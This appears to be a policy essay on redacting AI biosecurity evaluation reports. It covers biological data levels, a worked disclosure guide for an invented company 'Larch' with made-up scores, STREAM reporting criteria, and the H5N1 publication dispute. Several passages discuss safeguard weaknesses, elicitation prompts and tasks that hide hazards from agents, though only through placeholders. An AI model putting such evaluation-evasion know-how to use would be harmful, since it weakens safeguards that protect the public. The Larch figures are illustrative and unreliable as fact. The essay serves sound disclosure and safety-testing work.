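Reviewers could disagree about whether a threat model is publishable. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, who want to make one of the most tightly regulated pathogens and whose main obstacle is specialized laboratory technique. One reviewer could publish that because it names no pathogen or step, while another could decide that it belongs in Tier 2 because an attacker, a budget, a goal and an obstacle make a fully specified threat model.

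The witness procedure resolves the conflict between the Forum's tiers and STREAM over elicitation. The company keeps the prompts out of the report, shows them to an independent party, and publishes that party's statement along with the number of hours spent. This follows the Forum's tiers and still earns the marks under STREAM. The right witness depends on the material. A nonprofit tester could see Tier 2 material such as prompts, but Tier 3 material, such as specific training data, is closed even to trusted networks, so a government institute would be the safer choice for that.

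The two documents also differ on how much to report when a test goes badly. STREAM's requirements are the same whatever the score, while the Forum allows a company to disclose much less once a model crosses a threshold. A company could easily use the Forum's advice to justify a very short report, but it would have a weak case for omitting the number of questions or the margin of error, which are no more useful to an attacker when the score is high.

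US classification guides don't have this problem because they never require anyone to publish. A guide for AI reports would be meant to let outsiders check a claim, so for each detail it would need to specify whether the evaluator must publish it, may publish it or must withhold it, and what to publish in place of anything withheld.

### Sensitivity levels for biological data

The closest thing in 2026 to classification levels for AI and biology applies to training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created pathogen data, arguing that a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. When developers left viral data out of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on virus-related tasks. Training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans restored some of the ability.

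| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants | Users under managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses likely to cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
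| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | How variants become worse than known natural strains, for viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure system where they run their code on the data and can take out only results that someone has checked. The check could block dangerous sequences and usable protocols but allow statistics and harmless summaries. This is much like a public-release review, and a reviewer of AI reports could similarly release averages even when individual records must be withheld.

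The proposal's procedures are closer to those of a defense guide than the Forum's tiers are. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. The scientist leading a project would choose the level before collecting any data, a committee would review the choice within a guaranteed time, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Each type of data has one level, based on what an AI system could do with the data, which roughly indicates the potential damage. The restrictions have no normal expiry date, but they would end for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, which works like a declassification event.

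The entries are less finished. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing research rules for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, yet they define four of their five levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They acknowledge that the board would have to replace that phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities, and that the levels rest on an untested assumption. If models can work out how dangerous a virus is from genetic sequences alone, which are mostly at the lowest restricted level, the order of the levels would have to change.

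The outbreak exception has drawn an objection too. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post otherwise friendly to the proposal, points out that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, such as how mutations affected how well it bound to human cells. The exception would have covered that work once somebody invoked it, but a slow decision could do real harm in the first weeks of an outbreak, when nobody is sure how significant it is.

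Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, and that the five levels are an attempt to design them. A related proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), sorts the AI tools themselves by risk and sets criteria for who counts as a legitimate user.

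An AI evaluator can't simply apply the data levels to a test. The levels rate what a model could learn from a large collection of data, but the danger in a report is often a single sentence that a person could act on. Ten thousand measurements of how virus variants bind to cells might be BDL-3 or BDL-4, but an evaluator could still safely publish their average. A grading key that explains why one laboratory step keeps failing contains hardly any data, so a scheme based on data types and quantities might rate it BDL-0, even though that explanation may be the most useful line in the file to someone trying to grow the virus.

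## A worked guide for one AI biology evaluation

Drafting a guide for one test is a good way to find out whether reviewers of AI reports could work from a written list. The guide below is an illustration that no company or agency uses, and its test, model and scores are made up.

Suppose a company called Larch is about to release a model, Larch 4. Its testers run the Failed Experiment Test, which has 120 questions, 30 on each of four subtopics. Each question describes a failed laboratory experiment and asks for a written explanation of the cause. Two subtopics, cell culture and DNA cloning, are ordinary laboratory skills. The other two are sensitive, so they are called C and D here. Square brackets replace anything hazardous.

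### Audiences and ground rules

A company has no use for Secret and Top Secret, but it does have to decide who may see each detail. ISED, Canada's innovation department, distinguishes three audiences in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. They are the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers who have to fix the model. Larch's guide follows this closely:

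- the **public**;
- **trusted reviewers**, meaning a government testing institute and one outside evaluator under contract;
- a **closed group**, meaning the government institute and the few people at Larch who run the test or repair the model's safeguards.

Reviewers also need a way to recognize hazardous details. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology topics into three sets for a related purpose, deciding which questions an AI model should refuse. Each set can be matched with one of Larch's audiences.

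| Set | Examples | Who should get an answer from a model | Audience in Larch's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | How to obtain live high-risk pathogens | No general users; biosecurity specialists only after extra vetting | Closed group |
| Biomedical dual-use research | Detailed general methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers | Trusted reviewers |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, and commonly known facts about risky subjects | Everyone | Public |

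A reviewer who is unsure about a sentence can ask how a model should respond to a stranger who requested the same detail. SecureBio, whose staff built BioTIER, already does something similar in its reports on AI models. Under its published principles, staff withhold hazardous material, which they identify by checking whether it falls in the BioTIER refusal set, consulting outside representatives, or both.

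The list won't settle every case. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review, but Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary of high risk as a gradient. A reviewer will therefore sometimes find a detail that resembles prompts on both sides of the boundary.

For those cases the guide needs a rule about doubt, and the existing rules conflict. When there is significant doubt, US defense officials favor openness and the Frontier Model Forum favors secrecy. Each rule suits a different part of an AI report. Publishing a score or a description of the test by mistake does little harm, so Larch's reviewers publish those when in doubt. Nobody can recall a laboratory instruction once it is online, so they withhold those when in doubt and ask the government institute, which has ten working days to answer. If the answer is late,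 the reviewers leave the instruction out and note in the report that the question is open.

Larch also copies two rules from SecureBio. Nobody may withhold a result because it makes the company look bad, and every report must state whether the withheld material affects its conclusions.

The guide allows four reasons for withholding a detail: laboratory hazard, protection of safeguards, test integrity (later models could train on the questions) and privacy. A real company would also want to withhold trade secrets, and it should list them as a separate reason so that its reviewers don't label them as hazards.

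### Details that Larch must publish

The first six entries become public on the day the report comes out. Larch fills in a figure wherever there is a blank.

| Entry | Reason for publishing | Damage expected | Public wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall score | Outsiders can't judge the claim without it | Slight. Attackers learn roughly how capable the model is, but they could also find out by using it | "The model answered __ of 120 questions correctly (95% confidence interval __ to __). Before the test, we set the threshold at __." |
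| 2. Human baseline | A score means little without a comparison | None | The number of people, their training, the time and tools they had, and their average score |
| 3. Example task | Readers can see what the test demands | None, if placeholders replace the agent, the procedure and the fix | One real question and its answer, with a label giving the kind and length of each removal |
| 4. Elicitation effort | A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard | Slight. Attackers learn how much effort may pay off | "__ testers spent __ hours on prompts and gave the model __." |
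| 5. Safeguard test results | Readers need to know whether ordinary users can reach the ability | Slight. Attackers learn how many attempts they may need | "The model refused __ of 200 harmful requests and answered __ of 100 harmless ones." |
| 6. Grader details | Readers can judge whether the grades are reliable | None, as long as Larch leaves out names, which could expose graders to pressure | The number of graders, their training, whether they knew who wrote each answer, and how often they agreed |

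Entry 1 includes a confidence interval because the 120 questions are only a sample of what Larch could have asked. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% might be no better.

For entry 3, Larch must choose the example before anyone runs the model, so that the choice can't depend on how the model did. Without an example, readers can easily misjudge a private test. Reed and colleagues cite 33 private questions about bioweapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, where readers couldn't tell from the description whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning. ISED suggests that evaluators could publish synthetic examples when the real ones are hazardous. A made-up question can't reveal anything from the test, but a company could accidentally make it easier or harder than the real ones,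 so Larch uses a real one.

Entry 5 has two figures because a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score on harmful requests. Marshall and colleagues therefore included 144 prompts that a model should answer alongside 398 that it should refuse for general users.

### Details that Larch withholds

Every withheld detail also has public wording, so the report never just goes silent on a subject.

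| Entry | Audience | Reason | Damage | Release date or event | Public wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Scores by subtopic | Trusted reviewers | Hazard, test integrity | An attacker learns which subject to ask this model about | Two years after the test | "A government institute has seen the scores by subtopic. Its view of our conclusion is __." |
| 8. Task text and grading key | Closed group | Hazard, test integrity | A novice could follow the fixes in the key, and later models could train on it | No date; yearly review | "Each question describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong." |
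| 9. Elicitation method | Trusted reviewers | Safeguards | Users could copy the prompts to get more dangerous help | When Larch has retired the model and the prompts no longer raise the scores of its current models | "The institute has read our prompts. Its view of them is __." |
| 10. Threat model | Trusted reviewers | Hazard | An attacker gets a list of the obstacles that the model removes | Three years after the test, if the institute agrees | The kind of attacker, whether the agent is known or new, and the ability that the test measures |
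| 11. Names of agents | Trusted reviewers | Hazard | Naming them draws attention to agents that AI models know well | No date; yearly review | "The questions cover several agents, including some that governments regulate." |
| 12. Specific model weaknesses | Closed group | Safeguards | Anyone could get past the model's refusals | 30 days after the institute confirms that Larch has fixed the weakness | "We report any weakness to our safeguards team and don't describe it until the team has fixed it." |

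Larch has to print the wording for entry 12 in every report, even when the testers found nothing. If the wording appeared only when they found a weakness, it would reveal that one exists. The Energy Department's "no comment" policy would fail in the same way if officials commented on false stories, because "no comment" would then suggest that a story was true.

Entry 12 has no fallback deadline like the Forum's 12 months. If Larch let people download the model, it could never fix every copy, so the details would stay closed permanently. Larch may find that acceptable, but other companies with similar models would learn nothing from the discovery unless the institute warned them.

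The table also leaves out facts that nobody would think of hiding, such as the date of the test. This omission matters when someone checks a finished report.

### One passage before and after

Larch's testers write this draft. The placeholders stand for details that a real draft would spell out.

> We gave Larch 4 the 120 questions of the Failed Experiment Test, which covers groups of [NUMBER] people with [TRAINING] who try to produce [AGENT X] and usually get stuck at [STEP]. The model got 78 questions right (65%). It did best on [SUBTOPIC D], with 27 of 30, compared with 17 on cell culture, 16 on DNA cloning and 18 on [SUBTOPIC C]. In one question, an experiment with [AGENT X] had failed after [STEP], and the model correctly named [CAUSE] as the reason. Specialists averaged 54%. The model's score rose most when we told it to [METHOD]. With its safeguards on, it refused 188 of 200 harmful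 requests, but it always answered if the user [WEAKNESS].

A reviewer with the guide sends back the following text, and prints the number of the entry behind each change.

> We gave Larch 4 the Failed Experiment Test, whose 120 questions each ask for a written explanation of what went wrong in a laboratory (entry 8). We are concerned about small groups with basic scientific training that try to misuse a known biological agent, and the test measures whether a model can give them expert advice on technique (entry 10). The model answered 78 questions correctly, or 65% (95% confidence interval 56% to 73%). Fifteen microbiologists with doctorates, who had eight hours and internet access, averaged 54% (entry 2). We decided before the test that a score above the specialists' average would be strong evidence of this ability (entry 1). A government institute has seen the scores by subtopic and agrees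 with our conclusion (entry 7). Three graders with doctorates in microbiology marked each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and they agreed on nine answers in ten (entry 6). We chose this example before the test, and it is typical in difficulty and subject: "An experiment with [name of agent] failed after [one step, about 40 words]. What went wrong?" The answer names [one cause, about 10 words] and gives [three corrections, about 200 words] (entries 3 and 11). Two testers spent 60 hours on prompts and gave the model web search (entry 4). The institute has read the prompts and considers the attempt serious (entry 9). With its safeguards on, the model refused 188 of 200 harmful requests and answered 97 of 100 harmless ones (entry 5). We report any weakness to our safeguards team and don't describe it until the team has fixed it (entry 12).

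The published version is longer than the draft, which rarely happens with redaction. Six of the guide's entries require Larch to publish information, and the draft had left out much of it, including the hours, the graders and the confidence interval.

The reviewer removed all four subtopic scores, even though the cell culture score, 17 out of 30, was harmless on its own. If the reviewer had cut only the score for subtopic D, a reader could have subtracted the other three from the total: 78 − 17 − 16 − 18 = 27. Cutting C and D would have hidden more, but a reader could still have worked out that the model got 45 out of 60 (75%) on the two sensitive subtopics together and only 55% on the ordinary ones.

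The example changed too. The testers had quoted a question that the model got right, which shows readers where the model is useful. The replacement is the question that Larch had chosen in advance, with the answer taken from the grading key, so readers can't tell whether the model got it right.

Energy Department reviewers hide topic numbers inside the brackets, but Larch prints its entry numbers because it wants readers to look them up. The twelve entries contain no hazardous detail, so Larch can publish the guide. It would probably keep any list of specific examples under "hazard" within the closed group.

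### Checking the passage against STREAM

Because Larch chose human graders and a human baseline, 23 of STREAM's criteria apply to its test. Five of them concern the whole report's conclusions, and McCaslin and colleagues let a company meet those once for all its tests. The other 18 apply to this passage. A strict reading gives these results, though another grader could reasonably disagree on one or two.

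| Category | Criteria | Fully met | Partly met | Not met | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Why this test is a good measure, and its limits |
| Test construction and grading | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Who wrote the answer key; what Larch told the graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Whether the tested model is the one on sale; whether its safeguards were on during the 120 questions |
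| Performance | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | The number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Human baseline | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | How Larch recruited and motivated the specialists; their margin of error |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 9 | 5 | |

The passage at least partly meets 13 of the 18 criteria, and Larch could fill every gap in the last column without publishing anything that entries 7 to 12 protect. The gaps exist because the guide's drafter started from a list of sensitive details. The identity of the answer key's writer isn't sensitive, for example, so the guide has no entry for it, and the testers forgot to mention it.

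Larch could add more entries, but it would be easier to require the testers to fill in McCaslin and colleagues' three-page template and then apply the guide to the completed template. Larch can't save space by referring readers to an earlier paper on the test, because STREAM counts only what is in the report.

Entry 9 is the only one that limits the score. The institute's statement can replace the prompts, but Larch itself would still have to list the harmless details of its elicitation, such as how many answers it drew from the model per question.

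#### What an outsider can still verify

A reader can recalculate the 65% and its confidence interval, and see that the specialists' 54% lies just below the interval. That supports Larch's claim that the model crossed the threshold, though the specialists' own margin of error might weaken it. The example shows what kind of problem the model had to solve, and the label "about 200 words" indicates roughly how much detail a full answer needs.

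Some checks don't depend on Larch. Marshall and colleagues run a public tracker of how often leading models refuse the prompts they should refuse and answer the ones they should answer. If Larch 4 appeared there and refused only 60% of the harmful prompts, readers would have reason to doubt Larch's figure of 94%. Because the two sets of prompts differ, a gap of a few points would not be a reason for doubt.

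If Larch published the guide before the test, a reader can also compare the report with it. If Larch 4's report has no safeguard results, Larch has broken entry 5, whatever reason it gives. Under ad hoc redaction, a reader would have no published rule to check the omission against.

Outsiders can't verify whether the answer key is right, whether better prompts would have raised the score, or whether the subtopic scores support the conclusion. They depend on the institute to check these things, and an institute that relied on Larch for early access might not want to disagree with it in public.

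### What a missing score gives away

Suppose Larch had no entry 1 and decided about the overall score after each test. Many developers do the same, and readers know three things about them:

- about 10% of models cross the threshold;
- developers withhold the score in 90% of crossings;
- they also withhold it in 5% of the other cases, perhaps because of a faulty question or a deadline.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models cross the threshold, and their developers withhold 90 of those scores. The developers of the other 900 models withhold 45. Of the 135 missing scores, 90 belong to models that crossed the threshold. A missing score therefore raises a reader's estimate of the probability that a model crossed the threshold from 10% to 90/135, or about 67%.

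The general rule is easier to see in odds. A score is 18 times as likely to be missing after a crossing (90%) as without one (5%). The odds of a crossing were 1 to 9 before the reader opened the report, and multiplying by 18 makes them 2 to 1. An attacker choosing a model can do the same calculation, so the developer has still pointed to the model despite withholding the score.

The developer can hide crossings better by withholding more of the harmless scores, but this gets expensive.

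| Share of non-crossing scores withheld | Estimate after a missing score | Non-crossing scores the public loses per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 45 |
| 30% | 25% | 270 |
| 50% | 17% | 450 |
| 90% | 10% | 810 |

In the last row, developers withhold scores equally often whatever the outcome, so readers learn nothing about the model from a missing score and the estimate stays at 10%. But this also withholds 810 scores that would have reassured people and helped no attacker. Developers of harmless models lose most, because they can't show their evidence. Some of the Forum's experts wanted more disclosure in those cases, which a rule that ignores the result can't allow.

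Larch could also publish the score whatever the result. Readers would then need no estimate, but attackers would see which models crossed the threshold. For entry 1 that does little harm, because one percentage for 120 mixed questions doesn't help anyone make anything, and a patient attacker could compare models without it. The subtopic scores are more useful to an attacker, so under entry 7 Larch withholds them for two years whatever the result. The public also has to wait that long to learn which subjects a model is weak in.

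Larch can safely make one kind of exception, where the condition for publishing depends only on a result that is already public. For example, it could publish some of the model's answers to harmless questions only if the model scores below the specialists. If those answers were missing, readers could infer that the model had crossed the threshold, but they would already know that from entry 1.

Larch could still leak the result through timing. If it publishes reports on weak models on release day but takes six weeks to publish reports on strong ones, readers can infer a strong result from a delay, just as they could from a missing score. The guide should therefore set the publication date before the test, and Larch should publish on that date, marking any parts that are late.

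### A new kind of task

Larch's guide assumes that a test consists of questions and answers, but newer biology tests often don't. In ABC-Bench, which Marshall and colleagues describe, models carry out multistep tasks such as programming liquid-handling robots. Suppose Larch's next test has six such tasks, and the model produces a log of several hundred actions for each.

No entry covers a log. One reviewer might treat it as task text and withhold all of it under entry 8. Another might publish a summary that lists each program the model used, in order, because entry 4 requires Larch to name the tools it gave the model. That order might amount to a procedure. Both readings are reasonable, so the guide is vague about logs.

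The scores also pose a problem. "Five of six" is too coarse to tell readers much, so STREAM asks for the number of subtasks and the criteria for success. If Larch adds the success rate for each subtask, readers get a much better idea of what the model can do, but attackers learn where it gets stuck. Entry 7 would forbid publishing those rates, though its drafter was thinking of subjects such as cell culture.

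Publishing an example can be harder too. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether an AI agent notices hazards without refusing ordinary research, using 61 routine tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. The paper includes two paired examples with their prompts, and the full set of 107 tasks is under restricted access. In a similar test at Larch, entry 3 would require an example, but a task that successfully hides a hazard from the model also shows readers how to hide one, which is a model weakness under entry 12. Larch could resolve this conflict only after running the test, because it would not know until then whether the model had missed the hazard.

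Larch could issue an interim memorandum, as defense officials do, but would have to write it before the first run, while nobody knows how the model will score. Drafting would take a day or two, and outside testers sometimes get less than a week with a new model.

If the testers go ahead without new entries, their least bad option is to publish the overall result, withhold the log, and say in the report that the guide has no entry for the log.

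### A detail that someone else publishes

Suppose a stranger posts 40 questions from the Failed Experiment Test on a forum, with their answers. Entry 8 has no release event that covers this leak. Larch could follow the Department of Defense, whose officials reassess a leaked detail immediately instead of treating it as declassified.

The reassessment is awkward because only one of entry 8's two reasons still applies to those 40 questions. Any later model may train on them, so test integrity is no longer a reason. The hazard remains because most people who read the forum can't tell whether the answers are right, and Larch would confirm the answers by confirming that the questions are genuine.

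However, Larch can't leave the leak out of its report. If its next model saw the 40 questions in training, the model's score will be too high, and readers need to know that. But disclosing the leak would confirm the forum post.

SecureBio's practices offer a partial solution. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with no one outside the organization, and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It also puts unique markers called canary strings in its tests, so that leaked copies are easier to find. Larch could add the score on a held-out set like this to the wording of entry 1, and print it in every report whether or not anything has leaked. If a model got 80% on the main questions and 61% on the held-out ones, readers would see that the 80% is unreliable, and Larch wouldn't have to say why. Larch would need specialists to write a second set of hazardous questions,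 and would have to keep it as secure as the first.

The solution is only partial because readers can compare dates. If the two scores had always been within a few points of each other and then differed by 19 points in the first report after the forum post, most readers would conclude that the post was genuine.

Published techniques cause a similar problem. Entry 9 protects the prompts that worked best on Larch 4. If an academic paper describes one of them, Larch might want to cite the paper to show that its testers used the best known methods. But the paper may cover a dozen techniques without covering Larch's model, and a citation beside the words "scores rose most" would reveal to users which technique to try. Larch could cite the paper as one of several sources its testers consulted, and let the institute judge whether they picked the right technique.

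## Who could issue a guide for AI evaluators, and whether it would beat case-by-case decisions

The invented company Larch wrote its own guide, so it decided what readers could learn about its own model. An industry group, an independent evaluator or a government agency could write a guide instead, but each of them, like Larch, would have some reason to withhold too much.

| Possible issuer | Authority | What it knows best | What it gains by withholding |
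|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controls its own reports, and can bind outside testers by contract | The model, its weaknesses and how testers got the best out of it | No bad headlines, and less help for competitors |
| Industry body | Whatever its members accept | How several companies run and report their tests | A modest standard that suits every member |
| Independent evaluator or standards body | Contracts, and the value companies place on its approval | How different models do on the same tests, as far as companies let it see | Future access to models, and test questions that nobody has leaked |
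| Government agency | The law, mainly over government information and nuclear data | What attackers are trying to do | No blame for a leak, and secrecy for its own weaknesses |

A developer could issue a guide immediately, because nobody else has to agree to it. It also has the facts needed to write the hardest entries, such as which prompts raised the score. But readers can't rely on a guide that its author can change at will. A developer that disliked a test result could move the overall score from "public" to "closed group" before publishing the report. It could rule this out by dating each version and freezing the guide from the first run of a test until publication. Even then, readers couldn't easily compare its reports with those of a rival whose guide withheld different information.

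The Frontier Model Forum's tiers show that competing companies can agree on categories, but not that they will follow them, since the three members' reports from spring 2025 had no sample questions. The Forum also openly gives "proprietary concerns" as a reason for keeping training data private, alongside the risk of misuse. Every member benefits from a commercial exemption, so none of them has much reason to argue against one. The middle tier also favors insiders. It counts other AI developers as a trusted network, so a company might learn things about a rival's test that a biologist without the right contacts can't.

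An independent evaluator has seen how several companies run similar tests, which would help it word entries that fit all of them. That experience may also worry companies, since Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Among the security risks of giving testers deeper access, they also list damage to a company's reputation if worrying model behavior became public. Many companies probably agree, but bad publicity isn't a security risk, and a guide would have to distinguish the two. A standards body that runs no tests wouldn't need to please developers to keep its access, but it would have to ask other people what the tests contain.

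Government agencies know the most about attackers, and that knowledge can change how people judge risk. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes a paper by Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, who wrote that enthusiasm can lead researchers to overstate the benefits of their work, and that people who know little about adversaries may discount the risks. They thought this was less of a problem at Sandia, where most researchers can see more detail about the threats.

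The government has limited authority over publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that a presidential directive makes classification the proper way to restrict government-funded basic research. The executive order on classification doesn't cover a test that a company ran on its own, so an agency could only offer voluntary guidance or attach conditions to a contract. Nuclear information is the exception, because the Energy Department can classify something that a private company wrote. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires the department to announce the decision in the Federal Register, though the notice needn't reveal any details.

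Agencies also tend to restrict access to their guides. Under the same regulations, people may see Energy Department guides only if they need to know what is in them, even when the guides are unclassified. A guide restricted this way would help the reviewer at an AI company, but readers of the finished report couldn't check the report against it. An agency with its own cyber operations might also prefer that nobody publish which weaknesses a model can find.

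### The ban on hiding embarrassment

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 limits the purposes for which officials may classify. They may not classify information, or refuse to declassify it, in order to:

- conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency;
- restrain competition;
- delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

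The nuclear rule repeats these bans and adds that officials may not use too high a level in order to restrict who sees something.

The ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment is about the official's purpose, so embarrassing information can still be secret. In the invented camera report, the sentence "No camera covers the north corner of the fence" embarrasses the laboratory, but it could also help an intruder. The laboratory may classify it to keep it from intruders, even if its managers are also relieved that nobody will read it. Since officials rarely write down that they want to avoid embarrassment, the ban would be hard to enforce alone. It depends on other rules that make officials describe the damage disclosure would cause, let colleagues challenge a marking, and give people outside the laboratory access to the full text.

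An AI developer writes the report about itself and is often the only one with the full version. If its guide forbids withholding a result because it makes the company look bad, the company may well mean it, but readers can't check whether it follows the rule. The rule would need at least four additions to be equivalent to the government's ban.

In a reversal test, the reviewer writes down, before withholding a detail, whether the company would also withhold it if the result were flattering. Suppose a company reported last year that its safeguards refused 196 of 200 harmful requests. This year they refuse only 160, and someone suggests withholding the number because it would tell attackers how many attempts they need. The same was true of last year's number, which the company published, so this is not a good reason to withhold the new one.

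A company may lawfully keep trade secrets from its rivals, so it can't copy the government's ban on classifying information to restrain competition. It can only require its reviewers to label redactions made for commercial reasons as "commercial."

Someone outside the company with no stake in the result has to see the full text and be free to publish a disagreement. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports came close, but Anthropic could have vetoed them.

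A ban on deleting embarrassing material would not have covered Anthropic's staff survey questions, because they were never in the report. The guide therefore also needs a form with required fields.

The Energy Department's ban on retaliation would also be worth copying, because the staff who ran the test will usually be the first to notice a suspicious omission.

### Two papers on bird flu

A dispute over two scientific papers in 2011 and 2012 shows what can happen when a government asks for redactions before working out the rules. The papers were about H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. The World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013.

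The US government had paid two groups to find out which genetic changes might let the virus spread more easily among people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Researchers use ferrets because flu spreads among them much as it does among people. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*.

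Paul Keim, who chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), pointed out that the mutant bird flu work matched at least two of the worrying kinds of experiment listed in an earlier report to the government. But Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that a member of an earlier expert panel said concerns about misuse "didn't really surface" when the panel considered such work. The panel had concentrated on laboratory safety.

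#### The advice to redact

The board advises the government but can't give anyone orders, and it could review a project only if the health department asked. The department asked in the fall of 2011, when the papers had already been submitted to journals. The board concluded that publishing them in full would do more harm than good.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, made the NSABB's advice public on December 20 in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The NSABB advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also advised that the papers explain the public health benefits and describe the safety measures. NIH added that the government was setting up a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

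The plan resembled a report with a classified addendum, but there was nowhere to keep the addendum. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the editors of both journals said they would decide on the cuts only after the government explained how genuine researchers would get the full text. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had proposed a system for this in 2007 and told the board about it, without result. Keim said that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job" and suggested that it might fall to the health department.

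#### The missing channel

Export law made the problem much harder. The United States and other countries restrict the export of information that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while the researchers share it freely. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that both groups lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, which brought their papers under export control.

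The effects were sometimes absurd. When the board met again in March 2012, the organizers needed American and Dutch export licenses so that foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

Diplomacy was another obstacle to limiting access. Countries where the virus circulates send samples to laboratories abroad, and an international agreement links those samples to a share in the benefits of the research. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February warned that restrictions could make countries less willing to send samples, and recommended publishing both papers in full.

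By the March meeting, the government still had no channel for sharing the details selectively. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that members had learned it "wouldn't be possible" to share them with some people and not others, which left full publication or none. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) is less definite, stating that officials had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring one. Members who thought redaction was impossible might reasonably have voted differently from those who thought it was only delayed.

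#### The reversal

The board also had new information. The research teams had revised their papers, and Fouchier had clarified that his altered virus spread through the air between ferrets but killed them only when placed directly into the nose or windpipe. Members heard unpublished data on how the virus was changing in nature and received a classified security briefing.

The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes how the two sides interpreted Fouchier's revised paper.

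| Question | The 12 members in favor | The 6 members against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Apparently not | Yes, immediately and directly |
| Does it describe a virus that is both airborne and highly dangerous? | It doesn't appear to | It appears to |
| Would publication help track the virus in nature? | It may | Perhaps, but not soon, and it could distract from more important mutations |

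The first two rows are about the contents of the paper, which all 18 members had read. Both sides said there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive research with selected people.

Outsiders couldn't tell what had changed the board's mind. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board never explained how much weight it gave each factor. One member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to keep its advice to redact, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. Another, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the organizers had designed the agenda and the list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports Osterholm's complaint that too many of the experts did this kind of research themselves and that nobody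 working on the front lines of flu surveillance was there. Osterholm also called the security briefing useless.

On April 20 the NIH director and the health secretary accepted the new advice. Fouchier still couldn't send his revised paper to *Science* because the Dutch government hadn't lifted its own export controls. Both journals eventually published the papers.

#### What rules would have changed

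The board had a definition of worrying research and a list of points to consider, both from 2007. But these were about as specific as the term "public safety" in an AI company's policy, and the board said that no specific guidelines existed for future flu studies of this kind.

That November, the board wrote criteria for when researchers and officials should consider limiting a paper. The criteria were whether the work makes a virus more harmful, whether the danger is near-term, whether countermeasures are inadequate, and whether misuse would take little extra information or skill. The board admitted that members would have to judge what "near-term" meant, and it didn't settle whether a paper had to meet all four criteria, so members might still have split twelve to six.

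Written rules would have helped more with the channel. To write an entry such as "full methods: vetted flu researchers only", a drafter has to ask who does the vetting and where the methods are kept. The Congressional Research Service lists five matters that any such system must settle:

- the criteria for deciding which information to restrict;
- who stores it;
- how to assess current and future researchers who want access;
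- what happens to someone who passes it on;
- how to share it across borders.

The government tried to answer all this in about three months while two journals waited. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for AI reports address the first point but leave the other four unresolved for trusted networks. An American evaluator who cuts hazardous biology from a report and sends the removed material to the UK's testing institute might also have to ask whether that requires an export license.

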